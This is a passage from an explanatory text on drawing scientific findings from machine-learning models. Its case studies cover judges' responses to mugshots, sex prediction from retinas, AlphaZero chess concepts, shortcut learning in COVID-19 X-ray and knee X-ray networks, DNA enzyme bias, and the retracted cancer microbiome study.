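AI systems may also take over some of the work of choosing the structure. Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026), in *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, describe how AI is starting to change the way scientists build and interpret models. Their program has separate steps for constraining, building and interpreting models. Using AI for the building step could widen the range of structures that scientists try, but a system that has learned from the scientific literature may favour the structures they already use.

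## Patterns that people have no name for

The program that recovered Newton's law could write it in terms of masses and distances because researchers had designed the network around those quantities. Laura's regression has the same advantage. Her inputs are things like grades and ages, so her findings are about those things too. A network given photographs receives only the brightness and colour of each pixel, and nobody could learn anything from the coefficient for a single pixel. The network may still combine the pixels into a pattern that predicts the outcome well but that nobody has described.

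An attribution map can show where in a picture such a pattern lies, but not what it is. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) mentions a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than doctors could. The X-rays apparently show physical causes of pain that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the researchers who built the network could not isolate them.

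### What judges see in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan propose a procedure for putting such patterns into words, and they tried it on judges' decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

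The researchers fitted one model to each defendant's charge, criminal record, age and gender, and a deep network to the mugshot alone. They used 22,696 arrests for fitting and 9,604 arrests of other people for testing. The two models together ranked a jailed defendant above a released one 78% of the time, and the mugshot network alone did so 62.5% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so by this measure the face carries

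$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5} \approx 45\%$$

of the predictable part of the judges' decisions. Measured by the variance explained, the share is 27%. Both figures are shares of a small total, since the combined model explained only 11% of the variance and the mugshot 3%. They also include some double counting, because a photograph reveals a person's gender and approximate age, which the other model already had. Even so, the judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from the mugshot far more often than the quarter with the lowest, by 20.4 percentage points.

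Most of what the network detected in the mugshots was new. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mugshots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists already knew to matter, such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. They also had people guess which of two defendants the judge had jailed. These ratings and guesses, together with age, race and gender, explained only 22% of the variance in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained almost 20%.

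Comparing real faces is a poor way to find the rest. If 200 yes-or-no features describe a face, and each is present in half of all faces, two random faces will differ in about 100 of them, and most of those differences have nothing to do with judges' decisions. The researchers also tried principal components, but the first nine, which accounted for 62% of the variation between the mugshots, gave them no useful insight.

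They therefore generated pairs of artificial faces that differ as little as possible except in the predicted risk of jail. Bocconi University describes the tool as a generative adversarial network. It contains a generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture, and a second network that learns to tell these pictures from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. If $m$ is the network that predicts jailing, one step of the method is, in outline,

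$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m(G(z))$$

where the gradient $\nabla_z$ gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Steps in the opposite direction lower the prediction. Changing the pixels directly could also raise it, but the result might be a speckled photograph. Changing $z$ keeps the picture a face.

Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited people online to interpret the pairs rather than doing it themselves, because an imaginative person can see a hypothesis in almost any picture. Participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned money for accuracy. Their accuracy started slightly above chance and rose to nearly 70%. They then described the difference in their own words, and according to Bocconi University, more than 30% mentioned being well groomed.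 Another group rated real mugshots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then generated new pairs with grooming held constant, and this time people mentioned a wider, rounder or puffier face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. The differences are as large as those for some facts that obviously matter:

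| Groups compared | Difference in share jailed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarter by the network's prediction | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarter | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarter | 5.5 |
| Violent and non-violent charges | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarter by skin tone | 4.3 |

The two features explain far more of the network's predictions than any known feature except gender, though there are probably others still to find. The researchers also set aside 19,009 arrests and did not analyse them until the journal had accepted the article. The main results were similar in these data. Holding data back this long is an unusually good safeguard, because people who try many models on the same test data can end up fitting those data too.

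This doesn't prove that grooming influences judges, because untidy defendants might differ in some other way that judges notice in court. To test this, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people to act as judges and showed them criminal records with randomly altered mugshots. Participants more often chose to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Randomizing the alterations rules out a link between the face and the record, but the participants were not judges, and the image generator may have changed something else along with the grooming.

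Judges might also be right to read the face as a sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated each defendant's risk of rearrest and found that a 10-point increase in risk went with a 6.1-point increase in the jailing rate. A 10-point increase in the face-based prediction went with a 7.0-point increase in jailing. If faces mattered only as a sign of risk, that same increase in the prediction would have to go with an increase of 7.0/0.61, or about 11.4, points in rearrest. Among released defendants, the increase was 6.1 points. The figure for jailed defendants is unknown, because they had no chance to be rearrested, but it would have to be nearly 29 points to bring the overall figure up to 11.4. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake.

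Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known that either feature was connected with jailing, though both are easy to describe in everyday words. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce a wholly new concept, as gravity and probability once were, because people have to be able to name what they see.

### Men's and women's eyes

Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a similar case from medicine. Eye doctors look at photographs of the retina every day, but they could not tell a patient's sex from one. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) reported a network that could. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. Heatmaps highlighted structures such as the blood vessels and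 the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but did not show how these structures differed between men and women.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot et al., 2021) points to another possible location, the fovea, which is the small pit responsible for sharp vision. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of held-out photographs from the collection it was fitted to, and in 78.6% of photographs from an eye hospital. At the hospital, its accuracy was 85% for eyes with a healthy fovea and only 69% for eyes with disease there. The network may depend on the fovea, although disease could also have lowered accuracy by changing the picture in other ways.

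In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) identified specific features, not just locations. They studied visualisations from their own network and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. They tested all 14 on separate photographs and found nine significant differences, then tested those nine on a further set and confirmed five. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

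Testing twice makes chance an unlikely explanation. If none of the 14 differences were real, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 0.7 of them on average, and only 0.035 would pass two such tests. But some of the five confirmed differences are related, because longer vessels naturally have more branches and cover more area. There may be only two separate findings, one about vessels and one about darkness.

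The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance or a group of non-experts before the training and much better afterwards. So people can learn to see at least part of what the network uses. But a list of average differences does not show how much of the network's accuracy those differences account for, and their cause is unclear. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average, and a camera with a fixed angle of view takes in more of the retina in a longer eye. That alone could put more vessels in the picture, in which case part of the finding would be about eye size and cameras rather than how blood vessels grow.

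### Chess ideas taught by example

People may not need to name a pattern if they can learn it from examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network still came to represent many human ideas about chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues showed that probes could predict these ideas from the network's representations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that people don't have.

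AlphaZero combines its network with a search that tries out sequences of moves. For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence it preferred with worse ones it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's representation after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence and $z_t^-$ the representation after $t$ moves of a worse one. A concept is then a list of weights $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

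The product $v\cdot z$ is a weighted sum that measures how strongly the concept is present, so the inequality requires the preferred sequence to contain at least as much of the concept as the other sequence at every step. Minimising $\|v\|_1$ keeps the concept simple, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder. In practice, the left side must exceed the right by some margin, or the best solution would be all zeros. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids. The researchers used positions where a weaker and a stronger version of AlphaZero chose different moves, because such positions probably require ideas learned late in training.

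Many of the resulting concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. The concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

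The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' 7,857. A concept counted as new if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. The filter removed another 27% of the remaining concepts. Because it depends on what occurs in human games, a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get the chance to use could still pass.

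Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

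| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved their score from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. But results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence that they got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

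The result is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that players who search for hidden ideas for a living would be less likely to do this. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have settled the question, but the study included such a comparison only for an early version of AlphaZero.

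In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it somewhere else, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the same square. The pawn move exposes Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, White would be lost. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice was surprising. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. With another concept, gaining space while a pawn behind, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed the one in a later puzzle.

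The researchers could relate the first concept to familiar ones, such as controlling space, but they admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. So the grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet state.

Chess also differs from the study of nature in ways that make this easier. AlphaZero learned from its own games, not from measurements, so it could not pick up errors from a faulty instrument or a biased sample. The rules of chess are completely known, and players can test an idea by playing it out. Ludwig and Mullainathan call such problems "closed world", because the laws are known and only the consequences are hard to calculate. Problems involving judges' decisions or retinas are "open world", because the relation itself is unknown. A pattern that AlphaZero relies on is therefore probably good chess, while a network fitted to photographs may have learned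 a quirk of those photographs.

### Solutions that physicists cannot understand

The physicist Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that computers will soon solve problems in ways that physicists can't follow, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because he sees the whole goal of physics as understanding things from first principles. He still thinks that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough to understand. His views appear in "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?" (MIT Technology Review, 30 November 2026), an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the excerpt.

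Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the chess study, has shifted her work towards teaching people at least some of what networks have learned. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The study started with grandmasters partly because an idea just beyond the best human players is out of reach for everyone else. Kim also has a personal motive, as she wants her young children to be able to enjoy understanding something deeply.

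According to the Newsroom America excerpt, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. The first claim seems too pessimistic. The ophthalmologists learned from photographs of patients whose sex was on record, and any dataset with known outcomes can supply similar exercises. A biologist could practise guessing which of two DNA sequences a protein binds, and check the guesses against laboratory results instead of the network's output. That would improve on the chess study, where both the puzzles and the answers came from AlphaZero.

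The second part is harder to answer. Grandmasters can win games with ideas they have learned but can't state, and doctors can diagnose with an unexplained skill. But a physicist who could reliably pick out the right solution without being able to derive it or say why it works would still lack what Krenn wants from physics. Breaking a solution into smaller pieces helps only if each piece makes sense on its own, and nobody can guarantee that in advance.

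## When the network has learned the measurement or the sample

The extra blood vessels in photographs of men's retinas may come partly from the camera. A network can describe its data accurately but still be wrong about nature whenever a pattern in the data comes from the instrument, the choice of cases or the processing of the measurements.

### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 scans for a study of a disease. At hospital A, 80% of the patients are ill, because other doctors send it their difficult cases, compared with only 20% at hospital B. Each hospital's scanner also leaves its own faint mark in the corner of every scan.

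A network that uses only the mark can answer "ill" for every scan from A and "healthy" for every scan from B. It is correct for 400 patients at each hospital, or 80% of the total. It will do just as well on held-out scans from the same two hospitals. At a new hospital, where half the patients are ill and the mark is unrelated to illness, it will be right only half the time.

The fitting worked correctly. A patient whose scan has A's mark has an 80% chance of being ill, so even the optimal predictor would use the mark. An analyst could also correctly say that the network relies on the corner of the picture, but would be wrong to conclude that the corner has something to do with the disease.

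A genuine sign of the disease doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a shadow appears in 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, at both hospitals. The mark from A makes the odds of illness 4 to 1, and the presence or absence of the shadow multiplies them by 7/3 or 3/7. For a patient at A without a shadow, the odds are

$$4 \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 1.7$$

which is still more likely ill than healthy. The four possible combinations give these probabilities of illness:

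| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Mark of hospital A | 90% | 63% |
| Mark of hospital B | 37% | 10% |

The best yes-or-no answer is therefore "ill" for everyone at A and "healthy" for everyone at B, whether or not there is a shadow. A network that used only the shadow would be right 70% of the time at any hospital, including the new one. But an analyst who compared the two networks on held-out scans would choose the one that uses the mark, because it would be right on 80% of them.

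*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for a study of prostate biopsies, describes the same danger in real data. Different scanners had digitised the biopsies of different groups of patients, and cancer severity differed between the groups. The plan warns that results will look too good if the validation data contain the same link between scanner and severity.

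### Inputs without names

In a regression, every input is a named column. The scanner's mark could enter the model only if somebody measured it, and an analyst who saw a column called "mark in the corner" would question it at once. A scan enters a network as perhaps a million brightness values. Some of those values record the mark, but none is labeled as doing so, so the analyst has no column to examine or adjust for.

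If the analyst knows which hospital each scan came from, she can compare patients within one hospital, where every scan has the same mark. The network that uses only the mark would give all of them the same output, showing her that it can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. This works only if somebody recorded the source of the artefact and each hospital has both ill and healthy patients.

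Regression on named columns can also mislead. If the pupils in Laura's data came from two schools, one of which taught both subjects better, her slope would partly reflect the difference between the schools, which is omitted-variable bias. A column can also contain an artefact that its name doesn't reveal. If one scanner slightly enlarges its pictures, a column called "heart size" partly records which scanner was used. Still, an analyst with 32 columns can ask how each one was produced, which nobody can do with a million pixels.

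### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) fitted networks in the same way to find out what they learned. Its first dataset, like those of the earlier groups, took X-rays with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 from one American hospital, and those with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 that other researchers had gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers.

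This is the two-hospital example with 0% and 100% in place of 20% and 80%. Any difference between the collections predicts the disease perfectly, and it is impossible to compare patients with and without the disease within one collection. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

Networks fitted to the Spanish data also did badly on data from elsewhere. DeGrave and his co-authors had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, because both groups of patients came from the same region. But the patients without COVID-19 all came from one hospital and those with it came from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

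To see what the networks relied on, the researchers used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right, because their style differed between the collections. Some maps highlighted arrows from journal figures and the edges of the picture.

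The researchers then edited the pictures to check the maps. When they replaced the marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect when swapped. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual pictures, so the exact factors mean little, but both edits clearly moved the prediction toward COVID-19.

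The researchers tested two less worrying explanations for the poor results in Spain, and neither accounted for them. The first was that journals tend to print X-rays with obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients counted as positive after a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. The drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second was that the network was too complex. The drop also remained when they replaced it with a logistic regression on 1,024 features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Using a simple model therefore doesn't prevent the problem if nobody knows what its input features represent.

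The networks could probably have learned some real signs of disease from these data. When the researchers trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect. But it also added and removed markers and changed the borders of the images.

Testing a network at a new hospital, the usual safeguard, can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either dataset. If men are more often ill in both places, a network can gain accuracy from sex alone, without detecting lung disease. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

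*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests COVID-19 datasets directly, using networks that each detect one particular shortcut. If such a "detective" can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This supports involving people who know how the images were made, though the three datasets may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or the position of the shoulders.

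Similar shortcuts appear throughout medical imaging. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several, including a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. In another, networks recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains that doctors had inserted to treat them. A network that recognises treated patients has learned little about the disease, even though the drain is not an artefact of the scanner. Many groups now start from the same large pre-trained network, so any shortcut in its representations can affect all their results.

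*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that closely resembles the scanner marks. Photoacoustic imaging makes pictures from the sound that tissue gives off when it absorbs pulses of light. The paper reports that individual devices leave fingerprints in the data, and that these bias the networks.

### Knees and beer

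Some of what the COVID-19 networks used was real, and separating it from the rest took careful work. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling made the problem easier to see by choosing outcomes that a knee can't reveal. They fitted networks to knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they had more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. The networks succeeded, though *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a later commentary, describes their accuracy for beans as only moderate.

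The predictions were too accurate to be due to chance, but they did not depend on any effect of beer on knees. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' hospital, Dartmouth Health, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If people drink more beer in one city than in another, anything in the X-ray that reveals the city helps to predict beer drinking. The bones may also help, because a knee gives some indication of a person's sex and age, and both are related to what people drink.

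Removing these clues helped only a little, because the networks then used others. Hill found that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. We would expect this if many features of a picture carry the same information. In the two-hospital example, an analyst could crop out the corner with the mark, but the hospitals' images might still differ in brightness, grain and patient position. The network could use any of these instead of the mark and lose little accuracy, just as a regression can use one of two correlated inputs in place of the other.

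The saliency maps for the bean predictions highlighted parts of the knee, as they would for any outcome. If the outcome had been medically plausible, such as pain, researchers might have taken the same accuracy and maps as evidence of a discovery. The network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than doctors could may still have found a real cause, since pain has obvious causes in the knee. But accuracy on similar X-rays isn't enough to show that a network has found one.

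### The enzyme that cuts the DNA

Sometimes researchers know about an artefact in advance and can measure it on its own. To find out which stretches of DNA are accessible in a cell, biologists add an enzyme that cuts DNA and count the cuts at each position. Tightly packed DNA gets few cuts. But these enzymes also prefer to cut at certain sequences, whatever the cell is doing. This preference affects ATAC-seq, a common method that uses the enzyme Tn5, more than it affects the older DNase-seq.

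*ChromBPNet* first fitted an ordinary network to predict the total number of cuts in a stretch of DNA and their distribution within it. Attribution scores for the total picked out the motifs of proteins known to open up DNA. Scores for the distribution picked out several motifs that matched no known protein, and the most prominent of these resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers. A biologist who didn't know about Tn5's preferences might have reported a new family of regulatory motifs.

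Their solution uses two networks. They fit a small one only to parts of the genome that are not accessible, where few proteins bind and the enzyme's preference accounts for much of the pattern. They then freeze its weights and fit a larger network to explain what the small one can't. *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* describes how the two combine. If $b_j$ is the small network's score for position $j$ and $r_j$ is the larger network's, the predicted share of the cuts at that position is

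$$p_j = \frac{e^{\,b_j+r_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,b_k+r_k}}$$

Adding the two networks' scores in the exponent multiplies their preferences. Suppose the enzyme alone would cut one position three times as often as its neighbour. If the measured ratio is also 3, the larger network has no difference left to fit. If it is 6, the larger network has to account for the remaining factor of 2. After fitting, the researchers remove the small network and study only the larger one.

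They tested the separation on GATA1, a protein that one of their cell lines does not make. A protein attached to DNA shields it from the enzyme and leaves a dip in the cuts, called a footprint. GATA1's motif should therefore show no footprint in that cell line. The uncorrected network predicted one anyway, identical to the small network's prediction from the enzyme's preference alone. After the correction, the network no longer predicted a footprint.

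A second check compared the results from the two enzymes. Both methods measure the same property of the same cells, so their results should agree once the enzymes' preferences are removed. On a scale where 0 means identical, the typical distance between the two measured distributions was 0.81. It fell to 0.58 for the networks' uncorrected predictions and to 0.26 after the correction. The first drop occurred mainly because networks smooth out the randomness of small counts. Some of the remaining difference is probably physical, since Tn5 is larger than the other enzyme and leaves wider footprints.

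The correction can fail if the small network learns the wrong thing. The researchers tried fitting it to purified DNA, which seems the cleanest way to measure an enzyme's preference, but this left part of the artefact behind, apparently because the enzyme behaves differently on DNA packed in a cell. It would be just as bad if the small network learned real motifs, because the correction would then remove them from the results. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* therefore confirmed that its small network had learned only the enzyme's motifs before fitting 1,015 models for 203 cell types. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin* retrained any model that still responded to the sequences Tn5 prefers after the correction.

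This approach depends on having data that contain the artefact but little of the biology. The enzyme provides such data because it cuts everywhere, including where no regulatory protein binds. The COVID-19 datasets had no equivalent. X-rays of healthy people from all the sources would have shown how the sources differed, but every X-ray in the journal collection came from a patient with COVID-19.

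### A shrimp virus in human tumours

Artefacts can also arise after measurement, while researchers prepare the data. In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that cancers have characteristic microbes. They had searched 17,625 samples of tumours, healthy tissue and blood for microbial DNA, and their models recognised most types of cancer with 95 to 100% accuracy. The models were collections of decision trees rather than deep networks, and each input was a named column with the amount of DNA from one genus of bacteria or viruses.

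The names of the most important inputs revealed the problem. The top input for recognising one cancer of the adrenal gland was Hepandensovirus, which is a shrimp virus, as Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University pointed out to Retraction Watch (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA*, 2024). Other important inputs were microbes from the oceans and other extreme environments.

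*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge, Salzberg and colleagues, 2023) traced these results to two errors. The first was that the original study had counted human DNA as bacterial. Many published bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, and the study had compared its samples with thousands of bacterial genomes but not with the human genome. In bladder cancer, it reported an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* DNA per sample, while the new analysis found 36.

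The second error came from normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between the laboratories that processed the samples. None of the 79 adrenal tumours contained any DNA from the shrimp virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had a value of 3.078874655 for the virus, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore use this value to recognise the adrenal tumours very well.

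To see how large this effect was, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every original count was zero. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original study's code. For the median type of cancer, the models recognised 94% of the tumours and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Since the original counts were all zero, the models could only have told the cancers apart by differences that the normalisation introduced.

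The original researchers defended their conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They said the normalisation had never used cancer type as an input. When they fitted models separately to the data from each sequencing centre, raw and normalised counts predicted cancer types equally well. They also estimated that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human DNA, and reported that cancer types remained distinguishable after more thorough cleaning.

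These arguments don't rebut the main criticisms. Normalisation could have added a tag without using the cancer type itself, if it used a variable related to it. The comparison with raw counts is weak evidence about bacteria if most of those counts come from human DNA. And 1% of the roughly 60,000 genomes in the database is still about 600, each of which can be wrongly matched to human fragments from every sample.

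*Nature* retracted the article in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The notice gave no cause but said the evidence no longer supported the affected conclusions. By then the article had 610 citations, and more than a dozen studies had used its data. One of those studies, by Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, had used the microbes to predict patients' survival. *Retraction Note* reports that they withdrew it because they couldn't reproduce their results with an updated analysis. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* dates this retraction to 2025.

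Salzberg's group then recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. According to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, many of the earlier counts were more than 1,000 times too high. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* reports that the group found no association with microbes for many types of cancer. Some links are well established by other evidence, such as the one between *Helicobacter pylori* and stomach cancer, but the claim that nearly every cancer has its own set of microbes has lost its support.

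### Recognising the chemist

A dataset can also mislead when every measurement in it is correct, because people decide what to measure. Chemists who develop drugs don't choose molecules at random. They work on the same few proteins for years and make variations of structures that have worked before. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, asked whether models that predict a drug's activity might be recognising the chemist. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

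They used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects, together with the authors of the publications the data came from. Like Poore's group, they used decision trees. The first model received a molecule's structure and had to pick its author from 1,815 candidates. The right answer was its first choice 27% of the time and among its top five 60% of the time. The second model had to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein. It received the identity of the protein and the first model's probabilities for the 1,815 authors, but not the structure. The scores below give the chance of ranking an active case above an inactive one:

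| Inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Protein and molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Protein and probable authors | 0.652 |
| Protein and structure | 0.656 |
| Protein, structure and probable authors | 0.658 |

Knowing who probably made a molecule was almost as useful as knowing its structure. A model with a score of 0.656 may therefore have learned which chemists work on which proteins, and little about why a molecule binds.

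The author probabilities still contain much of the structure, so the result is less damning than it looks. Blevins and Quigley recovered individual structural features from the probabilities, typically with a score of about 0.9. The second model may therefore have used ordinary chemistry, encoded in an unusual way. A cleaner test would give it the names of the real authors instead of guesses based on structure. For now, the experiment shows that we can't tell from a good score on these data whether a model has learned chemistry or learned to recognize the chemists. Blevins and Quigley advise fitting a model to the source alone for comparison, which would be useful in most fields. For the COVID-19 datasets, that model would have predicted the disease perfectly, exposing the problem immediately.

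### Distrusting a model and learning from it

All these researchers were auditing their models. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast the auditor, who distrusts the model and has facts or standards to check it against, with the scientist, who trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. Unlike the auditor, the scientist doesn't already know the right answer, which is why she is studying the model. Freiesleben and colleagues advise scientists to audit and improve a model, several times if necessary, before drawing conclusions from it.

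The same tools can reveal faults in what a network has learned and lead to real findings, and their output doesn't distinguish the two. DeGrave and his co-authors used attribution maps and an image generator to show that networks relied on laterality markers, which was a fault. Ludwig and Mullainathan used an image generator to discover that judges respond to grooming, which was a finding.

The same result can be a fault in the network or a finding about disease. *RoentMod* edited normal chest X-rays to add the signs of one disease, then ran existing networks on them. The predicted probability of other diseases also rose. An auditor would call this a fault, since the edit added only one disease. But if two diseases often occur together, a network fitted to predict both should raise the probability of one when it detects the other. A scientist might learn from this which diseases occur together,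 or only which ones radiologists tend to confuse when they label X-rays.

An audit can find only what the auditor recognises as wrong. Suspecting beer took no special knowledge, but someone had to know that Hepandensovirus infects shrimp and that Tn5 prefers certain sequences. This is a serious limitation for discovery, because a scientist looking for an unknown sign of disease can't reject every unfamiliar pattern, and an artefact that looks medically reasonable won't raise suspicion. Hill concludes that the burden of proof "goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine.

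The COVID-19 networks also relied on the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues attributed this to differences in how technicians positioned the patients and in whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or from the back. They were probably right, given how the datasets came about, but by the same reasoning they would have dismissed a real sign that radiologists had overlooked. Before the discovery of *Helicobacter pylori*, doctors thought it implausible that bacteria could live in stomach acid. Implausibility is therefore a reason to investigate a pattern, not to reject it. Gihawi and colleagues went back to the original counts to see whether the strange microbes were there, rather than considering them a fatal flaw in themselves.

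Going back to the data doesn't always show what the network responded to. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* looks for visible signs of genetic mutations in images of tumour tissue. Some slides had faint traces of pen on them, and the model's attention occasionally fell on these marks. The researchers could not tell whether the model was responding to the ink or to the nearby tissue at the edge of the tumour.

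## Testing whether a pattern found in a network is real

The researchers whose slides had pen marks could have cleaned off the ink, rescanned the slides and rerun the model. If the predictions had stayed the same, the researchers could have ruled out the ink as an explanation for them. Most patterns are harder to remove, so analysts usually start with easier tests, which rule out fewer errors.

### Five tests for a scanner's mark

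The two invented hospitals, with 80% ill patients at A and 20% at B, are useful for comparing these tests, because the right answer is known. A network that uses only the scanner's mark is right for 80% of the patients. The tests run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | Error it can exclude | Result for the mark |
|---|---|---|
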